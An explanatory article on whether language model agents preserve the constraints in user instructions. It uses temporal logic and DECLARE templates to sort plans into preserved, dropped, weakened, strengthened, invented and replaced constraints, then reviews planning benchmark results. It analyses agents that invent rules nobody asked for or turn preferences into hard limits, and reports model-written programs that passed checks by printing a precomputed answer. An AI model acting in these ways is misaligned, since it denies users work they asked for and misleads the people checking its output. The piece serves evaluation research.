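# Do language model agents preserve the exact constraints in user instructions?

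## What a constraint says and how a plan can change it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue and produce text. A language model agent is a system in which such a model also chooses actions, such as running a search, editing a file, sending an email or issuing a refund. A user gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent turns it into a plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for formally checking such systems, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions drawn from the tools the agent has. Some agents write the plan down before they start, while for others the only visible plan is the record of their actions.

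Most instructions contain a goal and some limits on how to reach it. "Find me a flight to Lisbon" sets a goal. "Under 300 euros, and ask me before you pay" adds two constraints, because each rules out some ways of reaching that goal. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a constraint as extra information that restricts what may happen in a plan. In one of the paper's examples, a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them, and the task is to swap the red and blue blocks. This takes four actions. If a rule is added that the yellow block must be moved immediately after any move of the red block, the four-action plan breaks it, but a six-action plan that also lifts the yellow block and puts it down again is still allowed.

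A constraint divides all possible sequences into those it allows, called its permitted executions, and those it doesn't. A plan also has permitted executions, often more than one, because it can leave things open. An agent preserves an instruction exactly when the plan and the instruction have the same permitted executions, which is a stricter standard than obedience. An agent that pays without asking disobeys the instruction. If it looks only at flights under 200 euros, it breaks no rule but still changes the instruction, and it may tell the user that there is no suitable flight when there is one at 250 euros.

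### Rules about sequences

English is too loose for comparing sets of sequences, so researchers write constraints in a formal language. A common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to specify concurrent programs whose runs could go on for ever. An agent's task comes to an end. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out what the same formulas mean on a sequence with a last step. A formula is true or false at a given position, and a sequence satisfies the formula if it is true at the first position. Besides the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), the logic has operators for time:

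- X φ, "next": there is a next position, and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position from now up to, but not including, that one.
- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later position. This abbreviates "true U φ".
- G φ, "always": φ holds at every position from now to the end. This abbreviates ¬F¬φ.

Because a finite run has a last step, a formula carried over unchanged from the infinite setting can express a different rule from the one intended. On an infinite run, G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often. On a finite run, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that φ holds at the last step, and F G φ means the same thing. X φ is always false at the last step, because there is no next step.

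Few people want to write such formulas from scratch. *A Declarative Approach for Flexible Business Processes Management* (Pesic and van der Aalst, 2006) offered office software designers more than twenty ready-made templates, each with a picture for the user and an LTL formula underneath. The templates are now named after the system that Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst built around such templates and described in *DECLARE*. Under these templates, anything may happen unless a constraint forbids it. That suits user instructions well, since a person who asks for several things and states one rule has normally left the rest to the agent.

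Four templates cover a good share of what people tell agents.

An absence constraint, G(¬a), requires that action a never happen. "Don't contact the customer" is an example. The template can also take a number. In their model of an online book purchase, Pesic and van der Aalst put "absence 2" on the payment, which allows at most one payment.

The response constraint means that whenever a happens, b happens later: G(a → F b). In the DECLARE system's hotel example, staff must bill every room service, but they may do other things first, and one bill may cover several services.

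Chain response, G(a → X b), is stricter than response because it requires b to come immediately after a whenever a occurs. In *Declarative Process Specifications*, Di Ciccio and Montali (2022) use it to model university admissions, where pre-enrolment immediately follows payment of the fee.

Precedence means that b may happen only after a has happened, written (¬b) W a. W stands for "weak until", explained below.

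Chain response requires b immediately after every a, so it entails response, which requires only that b occur at some point after every a. The reverse does not hold. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three short sequences, aaabc, abacb and abab. All three satisfy response, but only abab satisfies chain response. In aaabc the first a is followed by another a, and in abacb a c comes between the second a and its b. Alternate response is stricter than response but weaker than chain response. It requires b to occur after each a before a can occur again, so abacb satisfies it and aaabc does not. Responded existence is weaker than response, requiring only that if a occurs, b also occurs at some time, earlier or later.

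The ladder matters because a paraphrase can move an instruction from one rung to another without appearing to change it. "Bill the guest after room service", "bill the guest straight after room service" and "make sure room service gets billed" are on three different rungs.

### "Do not delete until I approve"

The operator U (strong until) is wrong for this instruction, although the English word "until" suggests it, because the formula (¬delete) U approve is true only if approval comes at some point. If an agent lists the old files, asks for permission, gets no reply and stops, it has done what the user wanted, but its run violates the formula because the user never approved.

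Weak until removes that demand. φ W ψ is true if φ U ψ is true, or if φ holds to the end. Under (¬delete) W approve, an agent complies if it deletes after approval, or if it asks and keeps waiting for approval that never comes. It breaks the constraint if it deletes first and asks afterwards. Van der Aalst, Pesic and Schonenberg (2009), in *Declarative workflows*, use the same formula for a hospital that treats suspected fractures. Surgery, fixation and a cast all have to wait for an x-ray, but a patient who gets none of the three needs no x-ray. *Time to Reason* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with temporal rules, writes the rule without W, as (¬B U A) ∨ G(¬B). Di Ciccio and Montali start from the later action and require that whenever b occurs, a has occurred before. All of these versions allow the same sequences.

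Using strong until (U) here makes the rule stricter, which could have odd results. If a planning program treats "approve" as an action it can schedule, it must include an approval in the plan under strong until, whereas weak until would let it do nothing.

Even the right formula may restrict an agent less than a user might expect. The formula (¬delete) W approve imposes nothing after the first approval, so a single yes covers every later deletion. A user who meant "ask me each time" needs alternate precedence, in which each deletion requires a new approval given since the previous deletion. The sentence "do not delete until I approve" fits both readings, so logic alone can't determine which one the user meant.

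### One instruction, 24 orders

Consider an instruction of the kind a software team might give an agent: "Back up the database and run the tests before you deploy; also email the team." There are four actions, which the letters B (backup), T (tests), D (deployment) and E (email) can stand for. If each happens exactly once, there are 24 possible orders. (The wording doesn't actually forbid running the tests twice. Counting each action once keeps the sets small enough to list.)

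The instruction contains two precedence constraints, (¬D) W B and (¬D) W T. Weak and strong until are equivalent here because every order includes all four actions. Eight of the 24 orders satisfy both constraints: BTED, BETD, TBED, TEBD, EBTD, ETBD, BTDE and TBDE. Deployment comes last in the first six and just before the email in the other two.

A set of precedence constraints that leaves some actions free relative to each other is a partial order. This one requires the backup and the tests to come before deployment. The backup and tests can happen in either order, and the email can come at any point. A numbered to-do list allows only one of the eight valid orders.

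The agent's plan may have rules that differ from the user's, and the differences show up in the sets.

| Rule the plan follows | Orders it permits | Shared with the instruction's 8 | Outside the 8 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup and tests before deployment | 8 | 8 | 0 | Preserved |
| Backup before deployment, nothing about tests | 12 | 8 | 4 | Dropped constraint |
| Backup or tests before deployment, either will do | 16 | 8 | 8 | Weakened constraint |
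| Backup immediately before deployment, tests before deployment | 3 | 3 | 0 | Strengthened constraint |
| As instructed, but email last | 2 | 2 | 0 | Invented constraint |
| Backup before deployment, tests before the email | 6 | 5 | 1 | Replaced constraint |
| Backup only after deployment, tests before deployment | 4 | 0 | 4 | Replaced constraint |

A stated constraint is dropped when nothing in the plan corresponds to it. Without the test rule, for example, the plan also allows the four orders in which the tests come after deployment. A constraint is weakened when the plan's version of it allows everything the original allowed and more. For example, reading "and" as "or" doubles the set of allowed orders.

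A strengthened constraint allows only some of what the original allowed. "Back up immediately before deploying" allows only the orders TBDE, TEBD and ETBD. Because nothing can come between backup and deployment, it also forces the tests to precede the backup, which the user didn't ask for. An invented constraint restricts something that the instruction didn't restrict, even by implication. The user said to email the team but didn't say when, so "email last" is an invented constraint, and it allows only BTDE and TBDE.

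A replaced constraint forbids something the original allowed and allows something the original forbade. If the plan reverses backup and deployment, it allows four orders, none of which is among the eight the original allowed, so any run would expose the mistake. The mistake is harder to catch if the plan requires tests before the email instead of before deployment. Five of the six orders it allows are then acceptable, and only BDTE, which deploys before testing, violates the original constraint.

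The same comparison works for constraints that aren't about order. A budget of 300 euros permits any purchase up to that amount. A plan that sets the limit at 200 euros strengthens the constraint, and a plan with no limit drops it.

The contents of the set also depend on which executions we consider. Suppose a plan weakens "test before deploying" to "test at some point if you deploy". The tests happen somewhere in each of the 24 orders, so this plan accepts the same twelve orders as one that drops the test rule. If we also consider runs that leave actions out, only the plan with the weakened rule forbids deploying without any tests.

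Every condition so far has been hard, meaning it must hold. Users also state preferences, which are soft constraints: they can be broken, though breaking them makes the result worse. Van der Aalst and colleagues include both kinds in their hospital model. The x-ray rule is mandatory, so the software blocks a cast without an x-ray. Rehabilitation after surgery is optional, because a young and mobile patient with a minor fracture may not need it, so the software only warns a doctor who tries to close the case without it. An agent that is told "preferably in the morning" and refuses every afternoon appointment has turned a soft constraint into a hard one. This shrinks the set of permitted executions, as strengthening any constraint does.

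### Why a correct run proves so little

Suppose the agent runs the tests, backs up the database, deploys and sends the email, in that order (TBDE). Six of the seven rows in the table allow this order, and only the reversed rule excludes it. One compliant run therefore can't show whether the plan was too strict, or even whether it contained the rules the agent followed. An agent that had lost the test rule and chose at random among its twelve orders would still test before deploying in two runs out of three.

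Repeated runs are better at revealing constraints the agent has dropped than ones it has added, because a dropped constraint should eventually lead to a violation and an added one never will. If the agent sends the email last fifty times in a row, it may believe it has to, or it might just be a habit, since an agent free to choose between eight orders still has to pick one. A better experiment would give the agent a reason to send the email earlier, such as a test suite that takes six hours and a team waiting for news, and check whether it still sends the email last. Without such an experiment, one needs the plan in a form that shows which choices it leaves open, such as a partial order, a list of rules, or a workflow with branches.

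An agent's numbered plan is a step-by-step model, and people who design business software found long before language models existed that such models can add constraints to a rule. Pesic and van der Aalst discuss the rule that two activities, A and B, must not both occur in the same case. This allows, for example, A three times, B twice, or neither. A designer working in a step-by-step language can't state the rule directly, so she adds a decision point with two conditions that leads to either A or B, once. The decision has to happen at a definite moment, but the original rule included neither the decision nor the moment. Pesic and van der Aalst call this over-specification. They also advise against starting from an existing step-by-step model when drawing up rules, because its unnecessary constraints tend to carry over. More generally, Di Ciccio and Montali explain that a step-by-step model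 can stay within what the real process allows and still leave out many of the permitted ways of carrying it out.

Comparing sets has a second limit, which better access to the plan doesn't remove. The comparison can show that the plan permits fewer executions than the instruction's formula, but not whether that is an error, or what kind. For example, the two orders that survive "email last" are exactly those in which the email comes after deployment. If the user had written "email the team that it's live", the same two orders would be the correct set, because nobody can truthfully announce a deployment that hasn't happened. The plan and its permitted executions would be identical in both cases, even though the agent invented a constraint in the first and correctly inferred one from the user's sentence in the second.

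Whether a constraint counts as strengthened or invented also depends on the wording. "Immediately before" tightens a relation the user mentioned, between backup and deployment, so it counts as strengthened. "Email last" restricts the timing of the email, which the user left open, so it counts as invented. A program that compares sets would treat both the same way, as smaller sets inside the eight.

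A backup from last month also precedes the deployment, so (¬D) W B accepts it. Most engineers would say that the instruction implies a recent backup, in which case an agent that backs up right before deploying has interpreted the request better than the formula's writer. Perhaps "recent" is the fair reading and "immediately" goes too far. Whoever writes the formula makes a judgement, knowingly or not, about what people mean when they ask for backups.

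### Two directions of comparison

Formal methods offer two kinds of test for such cases. A satisfaction check determines whether a formal specification allows everything a plan does. An equivalence check determines whether two formal statements allow exactly the same executions.

Satisfaction is the common check. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses it to grade language models on planning puzzles. The constraints are first written in a version of PDDL, the standard language for automatic planners, that can express rules about whole runs, and the English is generated from these formulas. The model sees the English and returns a plan, and a program validates the plan against the formal problem. In one puzzle, the model R1 ignored a rule about moving a purple box to a particular room, and the validator rejected its plan. The check works cleanly because the formula came first.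 With a real user, the English comes first, and a person or a model has to translate it into a formula. Dantas and colleagues note that well-formed output from this step often has the wrong meaning. If the translation leaves out the test rule, the checker will approve BDTE because it satisfies the specification the checker was given.

A plan can also pass a check by what logicians call vacuous satisfaction, which Di Ciccio and Montali discuss: a rule about what must follow a is true of any sequence in which a never occurs. In the deployment example, an agent that never deploys satisfies both precedence constraints while doing none of the work. The specification therefore has to include the goals (F B, F T, F D and F E) as well as the limits.

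Templates also differ in how early a violation becomes certain. If the agent deploys before running the tests, nothing it does later can undo the violation, but a monitor that checks each action can block the deployment in advance. If room service has not been billed, a bill may still come, so Van der Aalst and colleagues call the constraint temporarily violated. The violation becomes definite only when someone closes the case without a bill.

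An equivalence check consists of two entailments. Let I be the formula for the instruction and P the formula for the plan.

If I follows from P, every execution the plan permits is one the instruction permits. This is the satisfaction check applied to a whole plan instead of a single run. It fails when the plan drops, weakens or replaces a constraint and so permits an execution the instruction forbids. Dropping a rule that the other rules already imply changes nothing. Strengthened and invented constraints pass the check because they can only remove executions from the eight that the instruction permits.

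If P follows from I, the plan permits every execution that the instruction permits. This holds when a constraint is dropped or weakened, but fails when one is strengthened, invented or replaced. The two formulas allow the same executions only when each follows from the other.

A computer can decide either question. To test whether P entails I, it looks for a sequence that satisfies P and not I. Every LTL formula on finite sequences corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying the formula, so the computer can check whether the automaton for "P and not I" accepts any sequence. If it does, that sequence is a counterexample that a person can read. BDTE is one such counterexample for the plan without the test rule. De Giacomo and Vardi show that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so the known methods can become very slow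 as formulas grow, but the deployment example is small enough to work through on paper.

Comparing whole plans can make two errors look like one. Suppose an agent drops the test rule and also decides that the email goes last. The orders BTDE, TBDE and BDTE remain. Two of these are among the eight that the user's rules allow and one is not, which is the same pattern that replacing a single constraint would produce. Finding the two separate mistakes requires matching the plan's rules with the user's one by one, which is possible only if the plan is made of rules.

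An equivalence check is useless on an ordinary action list, because the list isn't a set of rules. Read as a formal statement, the list "tests, backup, deploy, email" permits only one execution, while the instruction permits eight. The plan therefore fails the check as too strict, and so would each of the other seven correct lists. The plan is actually too strict only if the agent would have refused the other seven executions.

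## Planning puzzles with added rules

A list of actions shows one way the agent carried out an instruction, but not the other ways it would have accepted. Planning puzzles partly address this problem because researchers can use a language model as either a planner or a formaliser. A planner writes the actions itself. A formaliser translates the task into rules in a formal language, and a separate program called a solver searches for a plan. Readers can inspect these rules to see how the model understood the instruction.

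### One added sentence

Huang and colleagues compared the two routes on a benchmark called CoPE (Constrained Planning Environments), which uses two small worlds. In BlocksWorld, a robot arm that can hold only one block at a time rearranges stacks of blocks using four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack). In CoinCollector, an agent walks through a house of 3 to 11 rooms to find and take a coin. For each world, the researchers wrote 100 constraints in English, averaging about 16 words, and paired each with one puzzle and its correct PDDL.

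The constraints fall into four categories. The examples below all use the earlier puzzle of swapping a red block with the blue one beneath it, next to a yellow block.

- An initial constraint changes the starting position. If all three blocks start on the table, two actions are enough: pick up blue and stack it on red.
- A goal constraint changes what counts as finished. If all three blocks should end up on the table, the agent only has to unstack red and put it down.
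- An action constraint limits the sequences of actions. The rule "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after" belongs here, and it raises the shortest plan from four actions to six.
- A state constraint limits the situations that may arise on the way. If no stack may ever be more than one block high, there is no plan, because the goal is itself a stack of two.

Only action and state constraints limit which executions are permitted. An initial or goal constraint changes the task itself. For example, the two-action plan for "all three on the table" would have failed the original task. A model that overlooks one of these constraints solves the wrong problem, which is a different mistake from breaking a limit. CoPE's overall scores combine all four categories.

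### Writing the actions or writing the rules

A solver guarantees that its plan obeys the PDDL it receives. Whether that PDDL matches the English depends on the model that wrote it.

For the constraint "Do not stack block1 on top of block2", Huang and colleagues' reference answer gives that pair of blocks a new do-not-stack property and lets the arm stack one block on another only if the pair lacks it. Rules about order need more work because an action in standard PDDL can check only the current state. For "You must visit the corridor before the pantry", the reference answer adds a flag that becomes true when the agent enters the corridor, and a check that keeps the agent out of the pantry until then. A model that omits the check has dropped the constraint, and one that writes the check but omits the step that sets the flag makes it impossible for the agent to enter the pantry.

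Huang and colleagues had models formalise the puzzles in four languages. The first two were standard PDDL and PDDL3, which has a section for rules about whole runs. The third was code for an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The fourth was LTL, which they tried only on the navigation puzzles. The model either wrote everything at once or formalised the puzzle without the constraint and then edited the result to include it. In some experiments, it also had up to three chances to repair code that produced an error message.

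A validation program called VAL checked each plan step by step against the reference PDDL, whichever route produced it. A plan passed if every action was possible at its step and the final state met the goal.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved without and with the added sentence. The PDDL columns are for the edit procedure without repairs.

| Model | Blocks, planner | Blocks, PDDL | Navigation, planner | Navigation, PDDL |
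|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 → 59 | 97 → 74 | 93 → 57 | 88 → 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 → 54 | 75 → 42 | 89 → 49 | 62 → 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92 → 48 | 66 → 37 | 84 → 48 | 58 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, non-thinking | 47 → 8 | 60 → 25 | 76 → 38 | 76 → 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 → 27 | 41 → 22 | 80 → 38 | 64 → 21 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 → 28 | 27 → 14 | 96 → 52 | 50 → 18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 → 2 | 3 → 5 | 79 → 36 | 4 → 2 |

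Adding a one-sentence rule to a puzzle often halves a model's score. Huang and colleagues report a drop of around 30% for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model they tested. In the four settings above, the drop ranges from 23 to 39 percentage points.

Gemini did best on the constrained blocks puzzles when it formalised the world first and then added the constraint. It solved 74% of them this way, compared with 60% when it wrote all the PDDL in one go. Repairs raised Gemini's score only slightly, to 76%, but raised DeepSeek-R1's from 42% to 56% because more of its failures came from faulty code. The models mostly did worse with PDDL3 than with plain PDDL because they made more syntax errors in it, even though PDDL3 was designed for rules about how a plan unfolds. SMT code did worse still, with Gemini solving 24% of these puzzles when it wrote the code in one go without repairs.

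An added rule can make a puzzle longer or unsolvable, so these falls don't measure disobedience alone. The prompt for planners asks for "the plan that would solve this problem" without mentioning that there may be none, whereas a solver can report that it found no plan. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later set of 100 constrained blocks puzzles from the same research group, ten of which had no solution. If a similar share of CoPE's puzzles are unsolvable, that could account for up to ten points of a planner's fall.

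The 2026 study also tested newer models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote PDDL that led to a correct answer for 76 of the 100 constrained puzzles, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B did so for 52. When the models had to write an ordinary Python program to find the plan, Qwen3.8-27B solved 66 and GPT-OSS-120B solved 34. The PDDL prompt included a correct description of the starting position and goal before the added rule, so the PDDL scores aren't directly comparable with CoPE's.

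### What "immediately after" rules out

The red-and-yellow rule is a chain response constraint, and it shows that a small change can weaken a rule. R stands for moving red from blue to the table, B for putting blue on red, and Y for lifting yellow and setting it down again. Each move takes two actions. R has to come before B because the arm can't lift blue while red is on top of it, which leaves four simple candidate plans.

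| How the model reads the rule | RYB | RBY | YRB | RB | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move yellow immediately after red | yes | no | no | no | Preserved |
| Move yellow some time after red | yes | yes | no | no | Weakened |
| If red moves, yellow moves at some time | yes | yes | yes | no | Weakened further |
| No rule about yellow | yes | yes | yes | yes | Dropped |

A model that drops the word "immediately" would accept RBY, in which the arm finishes the swap before moving yellow. RBY breaks the user's rule but has six actions, the same number as the correct plan. VAL rejects RBY, but a solver working from the weakened rule could just as easily return RYB. VAL would then accept the plan, and the mistake in the PDDL would go unnoticed.

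A model can also take "immediately" too literally. Moving a block takes two actions, picking it up and putting it down. If the formalisation requires the arm to lift yellow in the next action after "unstack red", the solver can't find a plan because the arm is still holding red, and the puzzle counts as failed.

Usually, though, an over-strict formalisation still leaves some valid plan, and CoPE accepts any valid plan. For example, if the model extends the rule from red to every block other than yellow, the solver returns RYBY, in which the arm needlessly moves yellow a second time. The plan has eight actions and breaks no rules, so it passes.

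Huang and colleagues' materials contain a small example of the same kind. In their LTL prompt, they instruct the model to write "must visit A before B" as (¬B) U A. This formula uses strong until, so it requires a visit to A even if the agent never visits B. The reference PDDL for the corridor and the pantry only keeps the agent out of the pantry until it has seen the corridor. If the coin were in the kitchen, an agent following the PDDL could take it and stop, while one following the LTL formula would have to walk to the corridor first. VAL would accept both plans, though the word "must" gives the LTL version some support.

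Huang and colleagues knew that a plan can be right when the formalisation behind it is wrong. They checked 20 samples, found no such case, and concluded that the rate was negligible. Twenty is a small sample for that conclusion. Even if all 20 had been drawn at random from the plans that passed, a true rate as high as 14% would produce no cases about one time in twenty. Comparing the model's PDDL directly with the reference would be better, but the same constraint can take many forms in PDDL, and they knew of no feasible way to do it.

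A program can also pass without containing the constraint in any form. In their 2026 experiments, Amonkar and colleagues looked at 2,000 formalisations of blocks, scheduling and logic puzzles and found 47 programs that only printed an answer the model had already worked out in its reasoning. These programs passed whenever the answer could be checked and was correct. Almost all of them were in Python. A model can't print a ready-made plan in PDDL because the planner has to find the plan.

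### Five kinds of rule about states

LexiCon, a benchmark by Mantenoglou and colleagues, covers five worlds: BlocksWorld, a grid of rooms with doors and boxes (BabyAI), parcel delivery (Logistics), a box-pushing game (Sokoban) and household chores (AlfWorld). Its rules use five constraint types from PDDL3, all of which apply to states (what is true at a given moment) rather than actions. In the table, φ and ψ are any conditions on a state. The first, second and fifth examples come from a LexiCon puzzle, and the other two are made up to match.

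| Type | Requirement | In LTL | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always(φ) | φ holds in every state | G φ | The green door is locked throughout |
| Sometime(φ) | φ holds in at least one state | F φ | You are in room 1 at some point |
| AtMostOnce(φ) | φ holds during at most one unbroken stretch | G(φ → (φ W G¬φ)) | Once you put the box down, you never hold it again |
| SometimeBefore(φ, ψ) | If φ ever holds, ψ held in an earlier state | (¬φ) W (ψ ∧ ¬φ) | You must have been in room 2 before you are in room 4 |
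| SometimeAfter(φ, ψ) | Whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or later | G(φ → F ψ) | Once you are in room 1, the purple box must at some point be in room 3 |

AtMostOnce counts stretches of time, so holding a box for ten steps in a row counts once. SometimeBefore is a precedence constraint with the later condition written first, and SometimeAfter is the response constraint applied to states. None of the five can require that something happen at the next step. SometimeAfter is the closest to CoPE's red-and-yellow rule, but a model that used this ready-made PDDL3 constraint would weaken "immediately after" to "at some point after". To keep "immediately", the model has to add new properties to the puzzle, as it would in standard PDDL.

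Mantenoglou and colleagues generate the rules automatically. Their program first finds a shortest plan for the puzzle without the rules, then looks for rules that this plan would break. It also checks that the puzzle stays solvable and that no rule makes another redundant. This is a good way to prevent models from passing by luck, because a model that ignores the rules and takes the obvious route should usually fail.

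### The locked green door

In Mantenoglou and colleagues' worked example, an agent in room 1 of a BabyAI grid has to reach a red ball. One is in the room behind the green door. Without constraints, the shortest plan goes through that door and takes four actions.

The puzzle then adds three rules. The green door must stay locked. The agent must be in room 1 at some point. Whenever the agent is in room 1, purple box 1 must be in room 3 then or later. The agent starts in room 1, so the second rule is already satisfied and the third applies immediately. The agent has to leave by the purple door, go through the blue one, and get the box to room 3. The shortest plan now takes 14 actions.

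Three models gave invalid plans for this puzzle. OpenAI's o3 took the longer route and carried the box, but its first action was to pick up the box while not facing it, and the agent must face an object to pick it up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to drop the box in room 2 while facing a door, although an object can only go into an empty space. Its plan then went to a red ball without the box, which would have broken the third rule even if the drop had worked. DeepSeek-R1 broke the same rule by leaving the box where it was. Only o3's plan accounted for both the locked door and the box, and its mistake concerned the state of the world.

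LexiCon records the same result, "invalid", for all three. It compiles the rules into the puzzle's actions before checking a plan, so a forbidden action and an impossible one both stop the simulation. CoPE has the same problem because its reference PDDL includes many of the added rules as ordinary action preconditions.

### Accuracy as rules accumulate

Mantenoglou and colleagues tested puzzles with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 constraints, with 30 runs for each data point, and asked models for the shortest valid plan. On BlocksWorld, o3, a reasoning model that writes out its reasoning before answering, found it in 76%, 30%, 26%, 10% and 0% of runs respectively. The other reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also did sharply worse as the number of constraints grew. With ten constraints, most models failed to produce a valid plan of any length on most puzzles.

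Models without extended reasoning had trouble with a single constraint. Each cell gives the percentage of puzzles for which the model found a shortest plan, then the percentage for which it found any valid plan.

| World, one constraint | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 3 / 16 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 |
| BabyAI | 17 / 26 | 9 / 17 | 12 / 20 | 0 / 0 |
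| Logistics | 0 / 3 | 0 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| Sokoban | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| AlfWorld | 0 / 0 | 15 / 21 | 3 / 12 | 0 / 0 |

These figures all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and CoPE's strongest model came out at the end of 2025.

Much of the fall in o3's scores could occur even if each rule stayed equally hard to follow as others were added. If o3 dealt correctly with each rule 76% of the time, whatever the other rules were, it would solve 44% of the puzzles with three rules, 25% with five, 15% with seven and 6% with ten. With 30 runs per point, the measured scores are too close to these to show that each rule becomes harder to follow when there are more of them. The plans also get longer as rules are added, which leaves more steps at which a model can lose track of where it is in the plan.

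Formatting errors also add some noise to the results. When a model writes an action in the wrong format, the verifier substitutes the permitted action with the most similar spelling. It did this for 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Sokoban plans with ten constraints, and for 70% to 81% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's AlfWorld plans. A wrong substitution could make a valid plan invalid, though the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

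### Breaking the rule or losing track of the world

CoPE's scores on puzzles without added rules give a rough way to separate the two kinds of failure. As a planner, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the 50-block puzzles without rules and 42% with them. Since it can track 50 blocks through a long plan, an added rule is unlikely to make it forget where they are, so most of its failures probably involve the rule itself. Qwen3-32B went from 4% to 3%, but it solved too few puzzles without rules for us to infer anything about how it treats them.

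This test is imperfect because some rules give the model more to keep track of. An agent that has to visit the corridor before the pantry must remember whether it has visited the corridor. If it enters the pantry too early, it may have ignored the rule or forgotten which rooms it had visited.

Newer models track the state of such worlds well. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models, without added user rules, on 360 new tasks from eight standard planning worlds, including blocks puzzles with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best conventional planning program tested solved 234, and GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-3.5 had solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when every name was replaced with a random string. In CoPE's version with meaningless names, the older Gemini 3 Flash scored 88% as a planner without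 constraints and 25% with them. This suggests unfamiliar rules remained hard for that model even when it could handle unfamiliar names.

Studies that sort failures by cause disagree about which is most common, partly because they define the causes differently. *PlanningBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning tasks with checkable answers, assigns each failed case one main cause. Omitted constraints or details account for 4.2% to 19.9% of failures depending on the model, and losing track of an evolving solution for 5.3% to 11.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest share of omissions, and GPT-5.4 the highest share of tracking errors. Most failures, between 60.9% and 83.5%, are wrong calculations or assignments, a category that includes errors of timing, scheduling and logic. Some of those may also break a stated rule. A model that books a room for the wrong hour hasn't forgotten the opening times,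 but the booking may still violate them. (These are shares of each model's failures, so a high share of omissions doesn't mean that a model omits constraints often.)

*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) reports that constraint violations are the dominant kind of failure, but it uses "constraint" to mean a rule of the environment, such as a wall that blocks the way. An agent that walks through a wall has misunderstood its surroundings and may still be trying to do what the user asked.

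When a model acts as a formaliser, a person can read the constraint in the code it writes. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 programs that Qwen3 and GPT-5 had written for scheduling tasks and logic puzzles. Most of the errors in meaning (95% for Qwen3) were constraints that the program included but defined wrongly. Missing constraints were much rarer. In one program, the model had treated a start time as an end time, which this report calls a replaced constraint. The solver raised no error because the code was valid, even though it described a different problem.

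Simply checking that a formalisation mentions every constraint in the instruction would therefore miss most of the errors in those programs.

### When a longer plan is a clue

LexiCon also compares each valid plan with the shortest possible one, which can reveal added restrictions that CoPE would miss. In the red-and-yellow puzzle, the model that extended the rule to every block produced RYBY, with eight actions. CoPE would pass it, but a LexiCon-style check would mark it "suboptimal" because the shortest plan has six actions.

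The clue fails if a shortest plan already satisfies the extra restriction. Suppose a model invents a rule that nothing may ever rest on the yellow block. The plan RYB already follows this rule, so the rule doesn't make the plan longer. It would do harm only in a puzzle where every shortest plan puts a block on yellow.

A plan can also be longer than necessary because the model used an inefficient strategy. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro blocks puzzles with no added rules. When each tower contained only one block that the goal required, the model's valid plans were as short as possible, even with over 100 such blocks. When each tower contained two, the model succeeded about as often (around 58% of the time), but its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. The researchers think it fell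 back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers. Corrêa and colleagues observed a similar habit in the reasoning of Gemini models, which often put every block on the table before building the goal. Someone who saw only the plans might think the model had invented a rule that all blocks must touch the table first.

With a planner, we can't tell from length alone whether a plan is too long because the model added a restriction or because it searched poorly. With a formaliser, we can. If a solver that guarantees shortest plans returns one that is too long from the model's own PDDL, the PDDL must exclude every shorter valid plan. Mantenoglou and colleagues already use such a solver, SymK, to calculate their optimum. Running it on PDDL written by the models would show which of them had added restrictions, at least where those restrictions make the plan longer.

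## Travel, household and shopping requests

Researchers who study everyday requests mostly check whether the result satisfies the user's constraints, so we learn much more from their work about dropped and weakened constraints than about strengthened or invented ones. In a blocks puzzle, a plan longer than the shortest solution can reveal that the agent added a restriction nobody asked for, but a family holiday has no comparable standard.

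### A trip on a budget

TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark, became a common test of travel requests. According to *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026), the benchmark pairs 1,225 requests with plans and gives the agent six tools for searching four million records.

The scoring separates two groups of constraints. Hard constraints are the ones the traveller states, such as a budget or a cuisine. Commonsense constraints are the ones travellers leave out because they seem obvious, such as eating dinner in the city where they are staying. For each group, the micro score is the share of individual constraints that the plans satisfy, and the macro score is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint in the group. A plan counts towards the final pass rate only if it satisfies every constraint in both groups.

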